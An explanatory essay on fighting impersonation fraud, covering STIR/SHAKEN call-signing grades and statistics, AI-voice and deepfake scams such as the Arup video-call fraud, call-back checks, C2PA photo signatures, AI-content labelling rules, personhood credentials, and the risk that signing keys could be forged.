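The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN. It relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers called keys. A phone company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the agency that regulates American phone networks, describes the process:

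1. The caller's phone company considers what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It records the number and a grade of A, B or C, signs the record and attaches it to the call.
3. Any companies that relay the call pass the record on.
4. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to check that the record is genuine.
5. It can then use the grade, along with other clues, to decide whether to block the call or label it as a likely scam.

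TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use its software.

| Grade | What the caller's company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
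| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, often because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The grades help identify robocalls, since a call graded C is about five times as likely to be one as a call graded A. Overall, 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. TransNexus doesn't explain why the three grades add up to only 47.5%. The share graded A had been 25.2% ten months earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

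Older telephone equipment cannot carry signatures, so many are lost before the call arrives. The network company TNS (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TransNexus suspects that some companies send calls over old lines to remove their own signatures, which makes the calls harder to trace.

### Why signed calls can still be fraudulent

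Signing has not visibly reduced the number of robocalls. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the monthly total about where it was in 2021, when large phone companies had to start signing calls. That total includes wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, and it might have risen without signing. Even so, Megaw's *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (2026) reports that Americans received 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025.

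Some phone companies give calls higher grades than they deserve. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed a number that belonged to someone else, yet Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis, which found that more than half of 12,900 calls spoofing the numbers of 47 banks, shops and healthcare providers had an A or a B.

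The caller's phone company earns money from the call, while any harm usually falls on another company's customers, so the caller's company has little reason to be strict. An industry body, the Governance Authority, can revoke a company's right to sign calls. But the FCC found that the Authority had permanently revoked this right on its own initiative only when companies failed to pay their fees or report the revenue used to calculate them. New York's diamond dealers were much harder on members who broke their word.

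The FCC itself has begun to act more forcefully. In May 2026 it proposed stricter checks on companies that sign calls. In November it cut off eight phone companies for ignoring requests to trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). It also voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026).

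Stricter grading would stop criminals from faking a bank's number, but they could still rent their own numbers and legitimately get an A. The grade shows only that the caller has a right to use the number. Bernard Madoff's clients received false account statements that really did come from his firm, and a signature would have made them more convincing.

### Impersonation and the Arup fraud

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency. Signed calls cover only part of the problem, because every age group under 80 lost more to scams that began on social media than to those that began any other way (FTC, 2026).

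It is unclear how much of this involves AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims of internet crime reported losing. Of that $893 million, investment scams accounted for $632 million and "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, for just over $5 million. The true figures are probably higher, because victims who don't realize a voice was fake won't mention AI, though some may blame AI wrongly.

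The engineering company Arup lost $25.6 million in the Hong Kong video-meeting fraud of early 2024. One of its employees had doubts about a request for payments, but put them aside after a video call. Police said that everyone else on the call, including the apparent chief financial officer, was fake, and that the criminals had used public YouTube footage to imitate them (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office (Fortune, 2024).

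The same check before the first transfer would probably have saved the money. Many firms have a call-back rule, which requires an employee who receives a payment request to phone the supposed sender on a number from the firm's own records. Many also require a second person to approve large payments. Both rules predate AI voices, because criminals were already forging emails from bosses and suppliers. The second approver should be someone who was not on the same call as the first, since one fake call could otherwise fool both people.

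Call-backs are cheap. If a firm makes 5,000 large payments a year and each check takes $10 of staff time, call-backs cost $50,000 a year, and preventing one loss the size of Arup's every 500 years would cover that. They work because faking an incoming call is easy, while intercepting an outgoing one usually requires taking over somebody's phone number. Criminals sometimes do this by persuading a phone company to move the number to their own SIM card, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about it in 2025.

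People can also check a caller's identity by asking about a shared memory. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

These methods protect people who already know each other. The café owner has no independent phone number for a stranger selling an espresso machine and no shared memories to ask about, so she still needs something like escrow.

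### Signed photographs

A group of technology and media companies founded C2PA in 2021 to do for pictures what STIR/SHAKEN does for calls. A camera that supports it creates a digital fingerprint of each picture and signs the fingerprint along with details such as the time. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. If someone later alters the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches the picture.

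The record shows where a file came from, but a camera will sign a photograph of a fake on a screen. Cameras can also have faults. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates behind its signatures after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that had no valid record of its own.

Most viewers never see these records. A screenshot does not keep them, and platforms often remove them. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, summarizes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded AI-generated material that carried standard signals of its origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had found on the platforms had a platform's label.

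At that rate, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 10 of every 100 realistic pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those. About 97 pictures have no label, and roughly seven of them are fake. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a picture is fake only from 10% to 7%.

### Labels required by law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make AI tools to mark AI-generated output in a way that software can detect, with exceptions for standard editing. It also requires users who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for obvious art, fiction or satire. Both duties took effect in August 2026, but an amendment gave makers of tools already on the market a few extra months to add the marking. The Act doesn't apply to people who use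 AI for purely personal purposes, and fraudsters will ignore it.

Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk reviews, found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts, whether the labels described how AI had made the content or warned that it could mislead. But labels that only mentioned AI did little to reduce people's willingness to share or engage with posts.

Labelling AI images may lead people to judge a claim by its picture. In an experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Someone could exploit that last effect by illustrating a lie with an old photograph. The labels did not make participants doubt true claims with unlabelled images, whereas Tulin and colleagues'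 warning video seemed to cause general suspicion.

Honest people who disclose that they used AI are also trusted less. Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. One designer told LeeYouk that they had never disclosed using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, because viewers might assume that the whole post was artificial. To address this, LeeYouk proposes a feed in which creators mark the altered part of a picture and explain why they changed it. In a test with 15 viewers, people used these explanations, but approving of a disclosure did not reliably lead them to believe the picture. The test was far too small to settle whether detailed labels work better than simple ones.

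### Proving that a user is a person

Online marketplaces have trouble punishing forgers who can simply open new accounts. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a solution in *Personhood credentials* (2024). It would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it.
2. The person's phone stores the credential.
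3. When she joins a website, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The site receives a code that stays the same whenever she returns but is different from the code any other site receives.

A marketplace could then ban a forger without learning his name, and he could not return with the same credential. Two websites could not compare codes to find out that they share a customer.

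However, a real person can still lie, let an AI agent use her account, or sell her credential. A fraud gang could buy credentials from people who need money, much as it now rents bank accounts. Each ban would at least force the gang to buy another credential, so requiring credentials would work best against fraud that needs thousands of accounts.

The largest attempt so far is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection agency ordered it to stop collecting scans. In January 2025, Brazil's agency barred it from paying people to take part, fearing that poor people could not freely refuse the money. A government-run system avoids that problem but gives the state more power. By the end of 2026, European Union members must offer citizens a digital identity wallet, which could become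 a basis for such credentials.

### Who loses privacy or gets shut out

Verification can exclude honest people long before it stops most criminals. If the café owner had an American phone that accepted only A-graded calls, it would reject about 66 of every 100 calls, judging by TransNexus' figures, and only about three of those 66 would be robocalls. Calls from customers of small rural phone companies would be rejected most often, because they are the least likely to arrive with a signature.

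Deaf people face a similar problem. Many call through a relay service, in which an interpreter passes the conversation on. One service, Convo, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C rating. Those users had to prove their identity and address to register, so phone companies know more about them than about most callers. The FCC is considering giving relay calls an A rating automatically, but worries that criminals could exploit the exception.

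Better grades also require phone companies to know more about their customers. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requiring phone companies to verify customers' identities and keep the information. This would make it harder for a fraudster to rent a thousand numbers, but also for a woman hiding from a violent husband to get a phone that nobody can connect to her. The stored records would also attract thieves.

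These drawbacks are easier to justify for some uses than others. A bank has good reason to verify who is moving money, and it is reasonable to expect a business that makes a million calls a day to prove who it is. Requiring proof of identity from everyone who posts a photograph would do more harm, especially to witnesses in countries that punish them. For this reason, C2PA lets photographers leave their names out, although a picture with no name gives viewers less information for judging it.

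### If someone could forge the signatures

All these schemes assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027.

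The companies named no algorithms and did not mention phone calls or photographs. Phone companies sign calls with an older method based on elliptic curves, which C2PA also allows. Outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect this method. If they did, anyone able to exploit them could sign a call as any phone company or a fake picture as any camera.

Phone companies could recover by replacing their keys, since a call's signature has to stay secure only until the recipient's company checks it. Photographs are harder to protect because people may need to check them years later. Once a camera's old key is no longer safe, a forger could make a new picture and date it 2025. Archives can guard against this by having an independent service record each picture's fingerprint now, using a post-quantum signature.

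Switching would take some engineering. The shortest signature under NIST's main post-quantum standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the one on a phone call. A photograph can easily hold the new signature, but the messages that set up phone calls are often smaller than the signature itself. American phone companies would have to adapt their equipment while nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned.
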